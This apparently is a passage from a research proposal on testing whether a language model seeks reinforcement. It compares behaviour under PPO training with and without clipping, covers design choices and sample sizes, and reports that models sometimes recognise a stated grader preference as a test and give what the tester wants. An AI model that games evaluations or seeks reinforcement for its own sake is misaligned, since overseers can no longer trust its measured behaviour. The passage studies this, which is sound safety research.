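| To value return up to a bound | keeps the sure option | still cautious, if it understands the payoffs |
| To prefer familiar safe options | keeps the sure option | no reliable preference |

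A model that valued return without limit would gamble in every case, so its copies should behave similarly under different training rules. In the reverse test, a reinforcement-seeker trained without clipping should become more cautious when it learns that clipping now applies.

Announcing the change in a prompt might not work, because Højmark and colleagues found that models sometimes recognize a stated grader preference as a test and choose what they think the tester wants. Contrasting sets of documents would reduce this problem. The documents should also state that the developers' wishes have not changed, because a model might otherwise take the removal of the clip as a hint to accept more risk.

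A null result would mean little if the model couldn't work out the consequences of the change. PPO's effect on a gamble is hard to calculate, so some documents should state directly which option training now reinforces more. If the model still ignored the change, it would probably not be seeking reinforcement. With 300 answers per condition, the standard error of the difference between two rates would be at most about 4 percentage points, but the experiment would also need several training runs for each rule.

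In a small experiment, reinforcement-seeking might never arise, so training would have nothing to select. *Physics of RL* suggests solving the same problem for reward-seeking by first fine-tuning a model to reason about reward in some of its answers. For reinforcement-seeking, researchers could start with a model that reasons about reinforcement in a tenth of its answers, then measure whether that reasoning spreads faster with PPO's clipping than without it.
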